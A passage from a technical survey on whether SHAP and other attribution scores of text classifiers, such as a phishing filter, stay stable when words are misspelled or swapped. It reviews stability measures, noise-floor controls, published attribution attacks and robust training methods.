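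Under this rule, if a misspelling lowers the score by the same amount in every context, the entire shift falls on the misspelled word and the other words' SHAP values don't change, even if the filter no longer recognises the misspelled word. In the filter that simply adds the effects of "gift" and "card", for example, an unrecognisable "card" falls from 0.40 to zero while "gift" keeps its 0.40. Steady values on the unaltered words are therefore no evidence that the filter has recognised the altered one, although the SHAP check is commonly read that way, and the value to watch is that of the misspelled word itself.

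A value can also stay the same because two changes in interaction cancel out. The rule requires identical masking in both texts. It also applies to Partition SHAP if both texts have the same tree and the program has enough runs to finish. Otherwise, an unaltered word's value can change because of the calculation alone.

### Four measures and their verdicts

A study of many emails needs to condense each shift into a number. Four measures are common:

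- **Cosine similarity** compares the proportions of the two sets of values. It multiplies each word's clean value by its later value, adds up the products, and divides by √(sum of squared clean values) × √(sum of squared later values). Identical proportions give 1.
- **Rank correlation** compares the order of the words. Kendall's tau, one version of it, takes every pair of words and subtracts the share of pairs that have swapped order from the share that have not.
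- **Top-*k* overlap** takes the *k* words with the highest values in each text and computes the intersection over union of the two lists.
- **Largest single change** is the biggest shift of any one word, regardless of sign.

The table applies them to the example and to the case in which the filter treats "acc0unt" as a mask. It also includes the intended-word share, which was 76% for the clean phrase, and Pearson's correlation, which is like cosine similarity but first subtracts each list's average.

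| Measure | "acc0unt" partly recognised | "acc0unt" treated as a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.33 |
| Largest single change | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Intended-word share | 73% | 67% |

Developers will call the same attributions steady if they report a cosine similarity of 0.97 and unstable if they report that the top word has changed. The intended-word share barely falls, even in the case of total loss, because much of the credit moves to "verify", which is also an intended word.

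Cosine similarity is an especially lenient test. It cannot fall below zero when all the values are positive, and here it is still 0.71 after the filter has lost the most important word. One word has even less influence in longer texts. If twenty words have log-odds values of 0.20 each and "account" has 0.35, reducing only the value for "account" to zero leaves the cosine at 0.93. Cosine similarity and rank correlation also ignore size, so both remain at 1 if every value halves. In a long email, rank correlation is too sensitive, because many words have values near zero and tiny changes reorder them.

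Burger and colleagues measured how much the choice of similarity measure matters. They altered words in short Twitter posts so that LIME's explanation of a DistilBERT classifier changed while the label stayed the same, and counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the explanations fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, the success rate was 88% for an overlap of word lists and 100% for a strict measure that counts the positions at which two lists differ. (They call this measure Kendall's tau, although it does not compare pairs.) Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, then the top two, then the top three, and gives less weight to each further step. Its rate was between 7% and 40%, depending on how fast the weights fell. They also used each measure to guide its own search for harmful changes, so the altered texts differed between measures. But the measures also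 disagree on a single pair of explanations. For the patient's message, rank-biased overlap gave a similarity of 0.75 and the strict measure gave 0.10.

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) favours rank-biased overlap because it changes gradually, whereas other measures of the top few words change in steps and often drop to zero. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) uses Pearson's correlation and divides the change in attributions by the change in the text's meaning. Replacing "press" in "press the delete key" with "hit" gave a correlation of −0.05 and a ratio of 30, while replacing it with "newspaper" gave a correlation of 0.6 and a ratio of only 1.1. Dividing by the size of the change makes sense, but the paper mainly measures meaning with a neural network that also reads tokens, so a misspelling could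 distort its measurement too. For spelling attacks, the number of altered characters is a safer measure of the change.

Dividing attribution shifts by the wrong quantity can reverse a comparison between models. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested two tree-based classifiers of network traffic, a random forest and XGBoost. They scored stability by comparing the average shift at increasing attack strengths with the shift at full strength. On one dataset, XGBoost scored as steadier, 0.176 against 0.093, although its average shifts were about ten times as large. A model scores higher on this measure when its shifts grow gradually, whatever their size, and XGBoost's did, while the random forest's reached most of their maximum at the first step. The raw shifts can't be compared fairly either, because XGBoost's are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probability.

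The misspelled word's SHAP value before and after the attack, reported in stated units, is the simplest and most informative figure for the misspelling check. The developer can also report a measure over the whole text if they choose it before seeing the results.

### Finding the noise floor

Attributions would shift somewhat even if the misspelling did not change how the filter processes the word. The size of this shift is the noise floor, and a developer needs several controls to measure it.

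Running SHAP twice on the same text shows how much its values vary when no words change. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues compute the attributions repeatedly and take the median overlap between the top words of each pair of runs. Kernel SHAP's results vary because it examines randomly chosen combinations of words, and LIME's results vary too. Burger and colleagues blame LIME's instability for the nearly 100% success rates under their strict measure. Without repeated runs, researchers would mistake that instability for an effect of the altered words.

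With Partition SHAP, the developer should also check that the values for both texts settle when the limit on model runs is raised. Repeating the calculation at the same limit is not enough, because an error caused by too few model runs recurs every time. In an older version of the SHAP code, random numbers are used only to choose between stretches with equally large effects, so repeated calculations give nearly identical values even when those values are wrong. The number of model runs needed grows quadratically with the number of tokens, so a misspelled text with 20% more tokens needs about 44% more model runs for the same precision. According to SHAP, its exact, permutation and partition methods all give the same answer when there is no limit and the grouping is the same.

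As the next control, the developer can make the same edit to a neutral word. If the attack puts a zero into "account", the developer can put one into "tomorrow" and see how far the other words' attributions move. If they move about as much as they did under the attack, the shift probably reflects the odd spelling or the extra tokens rather than the role of "account" as evidence. Atmakuri and colleagues misspelled the word with the most credit in each sentence and found large shifts, which they think may have come from that word's credit spreading to the others. Without a neutral edit, they could not separate this from the effect of misspelling any word. Picking the top word also introduces a bias if the values are noisy, because some words rank first partly by luck and their values would tend to fall in a second measurement even without a misspelling.

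To test whether the attacker's choice of misspelling matters, the developer alters the same number of characters in random places, perhaps 200 times, and counts how often attributions shift at least as much as they do under the attack. If this happens in half of the trials, the attack moves attributions no more than random typos typically do.

If the claim is about a training method rather than a single filter, the test should include retrained copies of the filter. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers. Each pair agreed on the vast majority of predictions, but the top quarter of tokens by SHAP value had an average Jaccard overlap of only 65% over four datasets and four kinds of network, so about a fifth of the top tokens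 in one copy were missing from the other's list. The overlap with a copy whose final layers were untrained was 29%, so most of the agreement came from what the classifiers had learned. One exception was RoBERTa on long film reviews, where the overlap was 50% between the trained copies and 85% with the untrained one.

A before-and-after comparison uses the same filter twice, so differences between copies do not affect it directly. Testing whether hardening makes attributions steadier requires comparing a hardened filter with an unhardened one, and these would differ somewhat even if hardening did nothing. Rajhans and Khawarev repeated their comparison of two classifiers with five random seeds. On one dataset, the average difference in stability was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so a single run could have favoured either classifier.

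The noise floor also differs between labels. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a network for each task, changing only the random seed. In one task, one class contained sentences with the name "John", and the other contained sentences with a random word in its place. The copies they compared were all 100% accurate. Their attributions, computed with a method that passes the output score back through the layers, agreed almost perfectly for the "John" sentences. For the others, the correlation with the average attribution was only about 0.7, since no word marked the class. Legitimate emails are similar in that they mostly lack signs of phishing, so a developer should expect noisier attributions for them and measure their noise floor separately.

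A low noise floor is especially important because the third premise claims that something has not changed, and large noise would hide almost any shift, making the attributions look steady. The developer should decide beforehand how large a loss of attribution is acceptable, then check that the noise is well below that limit and that total loss, measured by replacing the word with a mask, is well above it. If the limit for "account" is a fifth of its clean value, or 0.07, the worked example fails with a loss of 0.125, even though the label stays the same and the cosine is 0.97.

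### Shifts near certainty

The size of a shift also depends on whether the SHAP values explain the model's probability or its log-odds, because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change with further evidence, an effect called saturation. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the sum of the SHAP values by only 0.01. In log-odds, the same fall is from 4.60 to 3.89, and a drop of that size, about 0.7, would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.33.

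Individual SHAP values can still move by more than 0.01 on the probability scale, because some of the masked texts have mid-range scores. But the gains and losses must nearly cancel, so credit appears to move from one word to another even though the filter may just have less evidence overall.

The choice of scale can reverse the direction of a shift. In "verify your acc0unt", the misspelling raises the value of "verify" from 0.30 to 0.325 in probability but lowers it from 1.80 to 1.69 in log-odds. Also in log-odds, "your" falls from 1.33 to 1.11 and the altered word from 2.01 to 1.14. So "verify" seems to make up for some of the loss only when attributions are measured in probability. The interaction between two words depends on the scale, so the rule about which words can move applies to each scale separately.

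### The label and the attributions together

When the developer has set a limit for the shift, each attacked text falls into one of four groups.

| Label | Attributions | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The filter responds to the altered word much as before, or hardly needed it |
| Kept | Moved | The remaining evidence was enough, or the attributions are unreliable |
| Flipped | Kept | The clean score was close to the threshold, or all the values shrank in proportion |
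| Flipped | Moved | The filter lost evidence it needed, or the new tokens misled it |

If the label and the attributions stay about the same, the result is more informative when the misspelled word had a large SHAP value in the clean text. A word that goes from 0.35 to 0.34 has kept its influence on the score. If it had started at 0.01, it would have had almost no influence to begin with, and the result would reveal little about how the filter handles misspellings.

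When the label stays but the attributions move, researchers often conclude that the attribution method is unreliable. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) objects that the model may have reached the same label in a different way, in which case a faithful attribution should change. The paper adds that keeping the label is a weak requirement, since a classifier with two labels would keep it half the time even if it reasoned at random. In the worked example, the label stays, and the attributions count as moved if the developer compares the top word but as steady if the developer uses cosine similarity.

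A label can flip while the attributions stay nearly steady if the score only falls from, say, 0.51 to 0.49. A larger fall reduces the total credit, so the attributions can't all stay steady. If the score drops from 0.95 to 0.40 and the fully masked score stays at 0.10, the total credit drops from 0.85 to 0.30. Only the proportions can stay the same, and if they do, a measure that ignores size will show perfect stability even though the filter has failed.

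If the label flips and the attributions move, the misspelled word's new value helps show what went wrong. A value near zero suggests that the filter no longer treats the word as evidence, and a negative value suggests that it treats the fragments as evidence of a legitimate email. The other words' values are harder to interpret. In the filter that needs both "gift" and "card", making "card" unrecognisable reduces both words' values from 0.40 to zero, even though the filter still recognises "gift".

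## When attributions and predictions come apart under attack

A classifier can keep the right label after a small edit while its attributions change a great deal. Researchers have shown this in many text classifiers, usually by searching for edits that keep the label but change the attributions as much as possible. Most of these experiments used gradients and synonyms, not SHAP and misspellings, so they test the third premise only indirectly. They also haven't settled the dispute over whether the attributions change because the attribution method is unreliable or because the classifier has started to use different words.

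### Misspelling the word with the most credit

In 2022, Atmakuri and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the SHAP check. They computed integrated gradients for 872 sentences from film reviews, using a RoBERTa classifier that labelled 94% of them correctly. They misspelled the word with the highest attribution, changing "astounding" to "astoumding", for example, and then misspelled more words if necessary. An attack succeeded if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the attributions before and after it fell below a threshold. They tested three other kinds of edit in the same way.

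| Edit | Words it targeted | Average number of words changed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | highest attribution | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | found by search | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Inflection (such as a change of tense) | found by search | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | lowest attribution | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The misspellings changed the words with the most credit and the deletions removed those with the least, so the table does not show that misspellings disturb attributions more than deletions do. When Atmakuri and colleagues deleted only the word with the least credit, the attack succeeded for just 7% of the sentences.

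A faithful method should also produce some of this movement. After the misspellings, most of the cosine similarities were around 0.4. In a made-up twenty-word sentence, one word might have an attribution of 1.00 and the other nineteen 0.10 each. If the classifier stops recognising the main word and nothing else changes, the cosine similarity falls to 0.40, whereas losing one of the minor words lowers it only to 0.996. The label can stay the same without the main word, since the other nineteen may provide enough evidence. The 86% may therefore largely reflect how often RoBERTa lost its most important word, rather than errors in the integrated gradients attributions.

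The percentages do not carry over to SHAP, which can respond differently to the same misspelling.

### Searching for edits that move the attributions

Other researchers designed attacks only to change the attributions. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) masked each word in turn to measure how far the attributions moved, and used the results to decide the order in which to attack the words. For each word, they tried up to 15 synonyms and kept the one that moved the attributions furthest without changing the label. They tested the attack on six kinds of network, including BERT and RoBERTa, using five collections of news and reviews and attributions from plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights.

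In every combination, the attack lowered the correlation between the old and new attributions more than random synonyms did. For a news report about a possible American base in Romania, Pearson's correlation fell to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. But the attack also replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton" as a synonym, which changes what the report is about.

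In the synonym attack by Ivankay and colleagues, the choice of replacement mattered more than the choice of which word to replace. The attack lost little of its effect when they picked the words at random but still searched for the best synonym. When they picked the synonyms at random, the attack did only slightly better than a fully random one. If the same holds for spelling, a developer who tries one misspelling per word could miss the misspellings that change the attributions most.

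An attacker may not need access to the classifier. Edits that Ivankay and colleagues found for one network also changed the attributions of others. With a tenth of the words changed, the correlation between the attributions before and after the edits fell in some cases by about 0.4 more than it did with random synonyms. A fixed list of replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", also changed the attributions. Odd wording may account for part of that effect in any network.

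In December 2022 Ivankay and colleagues followed with an attack that uses a language model to propose replacements that fit the sentence. They measured fragility as the change in attributions divided by the size of the edit. With the new attack, fragility rose by 30% to 50% when they measured the edit by its change in meaning, and by 50% to 150% when they measured it by how much less predictable the text became to a language model. The earlier attack had made attributions look steadier than they were.

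One of their examples shows why the cause of a shift is hard to determine. In a report about Wi-Fi chips, the attack replaced "new" with "wireless", among other changes. The correlation fell to 0.27, but the classifier's confidence in "Sci/Tech" rose from 0.78 to 0.95. The edit gave the classifier new evidence, so a faithful method had to change its attributions.

### Five methods on two classifiers

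Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, compared five attribution methods under a similar attack. They took 500 correctly classified texts from each of two film review collections and replaced words with related ones, choosing the replacement that changed the explanation most without changing the label. When one word had been replaced, human raters scored the text's similarity in meaning to the original at about 2.7 out of 3.

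The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the words' ranks before and after one word is replaced, in the collection of short reviews. The middle column is from a control in which Yang and colleagues attacked the words in random order but still searched for the most disruptive replacement. The BiLSTM is an older network of the BiRNN type.

| Attribution method | BERT | BERT, words in random order | BiLSTM |
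|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Leaving out one word at a time | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Plain gradient | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that methods that alter the text are more stable than methods that use gradients. Their results only partly support this, since integrated gradients did better than leaving out one word. SHAP was not among the five methods tested, but it may be comparatively stable because, like LIME, it averages over many masked copies of a text.

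The attribution method and the classifier both seem to affect how much the attributions change. On BERT, the correlation ranges from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the method. With plain gradients, it is 0.48 on BERT and 0.75 on the BiLSTM. Tokenization may explain some of that gap, because BERT can split a replacement word into several tokens while the BiLSTM reads whole words.

Even LIME's good result depends on the measure. Its correlation on BERT was 0.80, but about 80% of the words changed rank. All the methods looked steadier on longer reviews, with correlations on BERT between 0.79 and 0.92. This is probably because one word matters less in a long text.

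### Later work with LIME and SHAP

The 2022 studies describe small networks and mostly gradient-based attributions. Later studies have turned to LIME and SHAP and have added stricter controls.

Burger and colleagues give an example in which LIME's explanation of a patient's message changed drastically if judged by the list of top words, but hardly at all if judged by the top word alone. In the original, "headaches" had a weight of 2.80 and no other word had more than 0.30. In the most heavily altered version, four of the top six words were not on the original list, but "headaches" was still first, with a weight of 3.06. The attack had mostly reshuffled words that mattered little, and it had also damaged the text. For a phishing filter, the equivalent would be a large change in the list of top tokens while "account" kept its high attribution.

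In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed SHAP values for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers of film reviews. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of different texts with the same label. It fell only from 0.1097 to 0.0945 when they replaced words with synonyms.

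That small drop is weak evidence of stability. Two favourable reviews usually contain different words in different places, so their SHAP values have little in common even before an attack, and a score that starts near 0.11 cannot fall far. The misspelling check needs to compare each text with its own altered version. Sakib and colleagues also acknowledge that the score includes noise from SHAP itself.

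*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of network-traffic classifiers, accepts an edit only if the classifier keeps the same label and about the same confidence. This excludes cases in which the classifier kept its label but lost much of its evidence. If the fully masked inputs also score the same, the SHAP values add up to about the same total before and after the edit, so any large shift must be a redistribution among the features.

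### Security classifiers that keep their labels

The most striking recent figures come from classifiers that read tables of numbers, not text. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on data about phishing web addresses and network traffic. They summarised prediction robustness with a robustness index, the average accuracy over attack strengths from zero to a fixed maximum. Their stability score for attributions, mentioned earlier, is the explainability stability index (ESI):

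ESI = 1 − average of [ *D*(ε) / *D*(ε_max) ]

Here ε is the attack strength, and the average runs over strengths from zero to the maximum, ε_max. *D*(ε) is the average absolute change in a feature's SHAP value at strength ε.

Two of the attacks, ZOO and Square Attack, led to opposite conclusions about the same classifiers. ZOO changes each feature slightly and uses the resulting change in the score to estimate which direction hurts the classifier. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that hurt it. The ESI figures in the table come from inputs that ZOO altered.

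| Data | Robustness index, ZOO | Robustness index, Square Attack | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| Traffic of connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

ZOO had almost no effect on XGBoost on three of the four datasets because XGBoost's score changes in steps. A small change to the features usually leaves the score exactly the same, which gives ZOO no direction to follow, so it alters the features more or less at random. Giving ZOO more attempts did not help on the phishing data, while Square Attack lowered the index to 0.362.

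Rajhans and Khawarev emphasise that even ZOO's failed attacks moved the SHAP values, so an analyst could see a correct label with a misleading explanation. The low ESI figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the index measures how early the shift happens, not how large it is. A shift that grows linearly with attack strength scores 0.5, whatever its size. A shift that reaches its full size at the smallest of the nine nonzero strengths and stays there scores about 0.056, which is the figure for encrypted traffic.

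An earlier study by the same researchers, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), found that labels and attributions failed together. It tested a small neural network on phishing web addresses. Accuracy fell from about 0.91 to 0.30 under the strongest version of one attack, and the features whose SHAP values shifted most overlapped with those the network's error was most sensitive to. Whether labels change under attack therefore doesn't reliably predict whether attributions will.

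A text classifier such as a phishing filter may keep its labels only because the attack's search method does not work on it, so a developer should run at least two attacks that search in different ways. The developer should also compute SHAP values for the texts on which an attack failed, because the attributions may have shifted even though the label did not.

The size and pattern of the shifts do not apply to spelling attacks. The attacks on the table could change every number at once, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, whereas a misspelling changes only a few words. A table also keeps the same columns after an attack, while a misspelling can split "account" into several tokens.

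### Recognising attacked texts from their SHAP values

Attacks can change attributions in a consistent way. In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) trained detectors to recognise attacked texts from their SHAP values alone. They attacked a BiLSTM by replacing words with synonyms until the label flipped, then computed SHAP values for the original and altered texts with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks.

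The table shows the best detector's F1 score for each collection. Half the texts in each were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.67.

| Collection | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Film reviews, long (IMDb) | 0.96 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.94 |
| News (AG News) | 0.91 |
| Film reviews, short (SST-2) | 0.77 |

In a two-dimensional map of the news texts' SHAP values, the clean texts formed four clusters, one for each news category. Most of the attacked texts fell into a fifth cluster, whatever their original category. This suggests that the attacks changed the SHAP values in similar ways, which would explain why simple detectors worked.

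Low confidence may explain the pattern more simply than a change in which words the classifier uses. The attack stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the text's score just past the threshold. SHAP values add up to the score minus a starting value, so a detector that uses them could partly be picking up unusually low confidence. A second detector given only the confidence would show how much this contributes, but Huber and colleagues compare theirs only with other published defences.

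The detectors also transferred poorly. One trained on long film reviews scored 0.56 on short ones, and the reverse scored 0.42, both worse than flagging everything. A detector trained on Yelp scored 0.71 on long film reviews, slightly better than flagging everything, and 0.66 on short ones, about the same as flagging everything. Whatever regular pattern the detectors found depends heavily on the dataset. It also comes from synonym swaps that flipped the label, so it may not appear when a hardened filter withstands a misspelling.

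Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* that an attack can flip a label while the explanation still looks normal.

### A fragile method or a changed classifier

In a 2021 study, Sinha and colleagues found that changing fewer than 10% of the words in a text lowered the rank correlation between the original and new attributions by more than 20%, and concluded that integrated gradients and LIME were fragile. Ju and colleagues cite this study as an example of a practice they object to, which is blaming the attribution method whenever the attributions change but the label doesn't. They argue that the classifier may have reached the same label in a different way.

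Ju and colleagues support the reply with an experiment on a BERT model that answers multiple-choice questions about a passage. When they replaced the question with an empty string, the model still gave the same answer for 64.0% of the items, and for most of these its confidence dropped by less than 0.1. A person would need the question, so an unchanged answer does not show that a model is using the evidence people expect. They also point to ordinary attacks on classifiers. If altering a few words can change a network's label, it can surely also change the basis for its prediction.

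This argument shows that the attribution method is not necessarily at fault, but the method could still be unsound. LIME can give different attributions for the same text on two runs, even when the classifier is unchanged. When Yang and colleagues compared methods on a single classifier, the results differed greatly between methods, though they tested each method on its own set of altered texts.

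Ju and colleagues found that when one tests attributions by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how far the score falls, the result depends on how one removes the words. Of three attribution methods, the one that works by deleting words did best when they deleted the top words, and the one that works by substitution did best when they replaced those words with plausible substitutes. If one ran this test on the words that SHAP ranks highest after an attack, using mask tokens to remove them would presumably tend to favour SHAP. The test measures how well two ways of removing words agree, and neither is an independent record of what the classifier did.

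If a developer masks whole words in the same way in the original and misspelled texts and allows enough model runs, the SHAP values depend only on the classifier's scores for the masked texts. Any remaining shift in the SHAP values then means that the classifier's score changed on at least one masked text, though that text may be unlike any real email.

Suppose that misspelling "account" in "verify your account" changes only one of the eight scores. When "acc0unt" is visible and the other two words are masked, the filter gives 0.06 instead of 0.30. Whenever two or three words are visible, it gives the same scores as before.

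| Word | Clean SHAP value | Value after misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| verify | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| your | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| account / acc0unt | 0.35 | 0.27 |

"verify" is now the top word. One reader could correctly say that the classifier changed, because one of its scores did, and another could correctly say that the attributions are misleading, because the classifier treats the complete phrase, and the phrase with any one word hidden, exactly as before. They disagree about which masked texts should count.

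A developer who finds such a shift can compare the filter's scores, before and after the attack, on the partly hidden versions of the email used to compute the SHAP values. If the scores differ when most of the email is visible, the filter is using its words differently in something close to real mail. A difference that appears only when nearly everything is hidden is weak evidence of how the filter handles the email that arrived. In either case the third premise is false for that email, so the developer cannot use steady SHAP values to explain why the label held, even though the filter may still recognise the misspelled word.

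## Whether robust training makes attributions steadier

Most of the classifiers in the experiments above had ordinary training. Robust training could plausibly make attributions steadier, because if a filter has learned to treat "acc0unt" as "account", the two spellings should have similar SHAP values. But robust training usually rewards a classifier only for giving the right label, whichever words it uses, so it may not make attributions steadier. The experiments so far give mixed results.

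### Four versions of a phishing filter

The phishing study by Sajad U P comes closest to a SHAP check on a hardened filter. It compares four versions of DistilBERT: one with ordinary training, one with noisy training text, one with adversarial training on embeddings, and one with both. For the noisy text, Sajad U P corrupted about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails. The adversarial training used the fast gradient method. If *g* is the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the embeddings, the method adds this shift to them:

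shift = ε × *g* / ‖*g*‖

Here ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient, so the embeddings move a distance of ε = 0.01 in the direction that raises the error fastest. Training then reduces the error on the clean embeddings plus half the error on the shifted ones.

The table shows each version's accuracy as random spelling noise affects more of the characters.

| Training | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
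| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| Adversarial (embeddings) | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Noisy text | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

About 61% of the emails are legitimate, so at 20% noise the ordinary filter did worse than one that labels every email legitimate. It must have flagged some legitimate emails as phishing because they were garbled.

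Training on noisy text accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It alone raised accuracy at 20% noise by 37.1 percentage points, and adding adversarial training gained another 1.6. All the versions used the same random seed, so a difference as small as 1.6 points could partly be luck. The test noise consists of the same random deletions, insertions and substitutions as the training noise, but is heavier at its highest level. Sajad U P acknowledges that the training does not fully cover optimised attacks.

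### The SHAP values of one email

To compare explanations, Sajad U P altered one 26-word phishing email by hand in two ways. The first altered version leaves out "security" and contains "acc0unt" and "reslt" (for "result"). The second leaves out "unauthorized" and contains "acount", "conffirm" and "$ervice". For each version, the study lists the ten tokens with the largest attributions in the ordinary filter and in the filter with both kinds of hardening. Sajad U P uses no measure of stability, but concludes that the hardened filter shows "substantially greater explanation stability".

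A count of the tokens that stay in the top ten does not support this for SHAP.

| Attribution method | Altered version | Ordinary filter | Hardened filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | first | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| SHAP | second | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| LIME | first | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| LIME | second | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Integrated gradients | first | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Integrated gradients | second | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

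Two lists of ten words picked at random from this email would share 3.8 words on average, so sharing three or four is no better than chance. The hardened filter does clearly better only under integrated gradients.

The check requires matching by word, which makes the SHAP comparison worse for the hardened filter. In the first altered version, the ordinary filter's list contains "acc" and "cala", which are pieces of "acc0unt" and "escalation". Both words also have a token on that filter's clean list. Counting these two matches, the ordinary filter keeps seven of its ten words, while the hardened filter still keeps five.

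In the hardened filter, "account" has the fourth-largest SHAP value on the clean email, at 0.034. No piece of it appears in the top ten of either altered version, but the word may still have kept its credit, spread over several tokens. In the first version, three pieces could total 0.032 without any of them making the list. In the second, the tenth token's value is only 0.006, so three pieces of "acount" could total at most 0.017, half of the clean value.

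LIME is easier to interpret here because it scores whole words. In the hardened filter, "account" has a LIME value of +0.101, while "acc0unt" has −0.078 and "acount" has −0.077. By this measure, both misspellings count as evidence that the email is legitimate. The same is true in the ordinary filter, where their values are −0.133 and −0.241. Hardening may have reduced the harm done by the misspelling, but these values don't show that the filter treats the misspellings like the original word. However, LIME's results vary from run to run, and these come from a single email.

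The steadiest word in the hardened filter's SHAP lists is "your", which Sajad U P never misspelled. Its two occurrences in the email have 38% of the absolute credit in the top ten for the clean version, 51% for the first altered version and 54% for the second. In the ordinary filter, the figures are 30%, 37% and 39%. But unaltered words are not always steady. In the hardened filter, the attribution for "identity" falls from 0.036 to 0.016 and then to 0.013.

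The published values also limit how much of the score the words can explain. The email has about 30 tokens. In the hardened filter, the ten listed values add up to 0.195 and none of the other twenty can exceed 0.0117, so the total is at most 0.43. SHAP values add up to the email's score, here 0.99, minus the score of the fully masked email. If the values are in probability, the library's default, the fully masked email must therefore score at least 0.56. The same calculation gives at least 0.61 for the ordinary filter. Both filters would apparently label a row of about 30 mask tokens as phishing, so the SHAP values divide only the rest of the score among the words.

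The SHAP calculation itself adds some error, because Sajad U P limited it to 500 model runs per text, while a complete calculation for 30 tokens needs about 600.

Even a clear difference in stability would have explained little here, because the ordinary filter also withstood the attack. Both filters labelled all three versions as phishing, with scores of at least 0.96. The deletions also complicate the comparison, because removing "security" or "unauthorized" can change the other words' SHAP values regardless of any misspelling. The study has no SHAP values for the filter trained only on noisy text, so it cannot show which part of the training affected the attributions.

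### The same prediction for the same reasons

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, argue that training should aim for steady attributions. In their view, a robust classifier gives the same prediction for the same reasons. Their example is a classifier that correctly labels a favourable film review both before and after an attack replaces a word. Integrated gradients attribute the first prediction mostly to "clever" but the second mostly to "cinema", a neutral word, so the second correct label looks like luck. The same classifier mislabels an unfavourable review when the attack replaces "dull" with "pesky", and integrated gradients again attribute the prediction mostly to "cinema".

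If the attributions are right, the shift in the first review was an early sign of the later mistake. Chen and Ji do not examine whether the attribution method can be trusted, so their argument, like the SHAP check, depends on the first premise.

Their method, feature-level adversarial training (FLAT), gives each word *w* an importance score *m*(*w*) between 0 and 1. The score depends only on the word, not on its context. During training, it is the probability that a random mask lets the word through to the classifier. Afterwards, the classifier multiplies the word's embedding by the score. Training minimises

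*L* + γ × Σ |*m*(*xᵢ*) − *m*(*xᵢ*′)|

*L* is the prediction error on the original and attacked texts, plus a term that encourages the classifier to rely on a few important words. The sum runs over the positions where the attack replaced a word *xᵢ* with *xᵢ*′, and γ sets its weight. If "fantastic" has a score of 0.9 and its replacement "marvelous" has 0.2, the pair adds 0.7 to the sum. Without the masks and the sum, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training, which only trains the classifier to label attacked texts correctly.

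The sum is also zero if both words have a score of zero, so equal scores do not guarantee that the classifier uses either word. *L* discourages the classifier from ignoring both, because ignoring useful words raises the prediction error and the added term pushes most words' scores towards 0.5.

### Ordinary adversarial training

Chen and Ji compared ordinary training, adversarial training and FLAT on four kinds of network, four text datasets and two attacks that replace words with synonyms. The table shows BERT's results under one of these attacks, TextFooler. The Kendall's tau values are for integrated gradients.

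| Collection | Accuracy under attack: ordinary | Adversarial | FLAT | Kendall's tau: ordinary | Adversarial | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.4% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Long film reviews | 3.8% | 23.3% | 28.4% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| News | 11.8% | 30.7% | 32.3% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Questions | 37.6% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

On the news texts, adversarial training more than doubled BERT's accuracy under attack but made its attributions less steady. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack in all 32 combinations of network, collection and attack. Kendall's tau rose in 14 of them, fell in 12 and stayed the same in six. For BERT and DeBERTa, the two networks most like those in current text filters, tau rose in four of 16 combinations and fell in nine.

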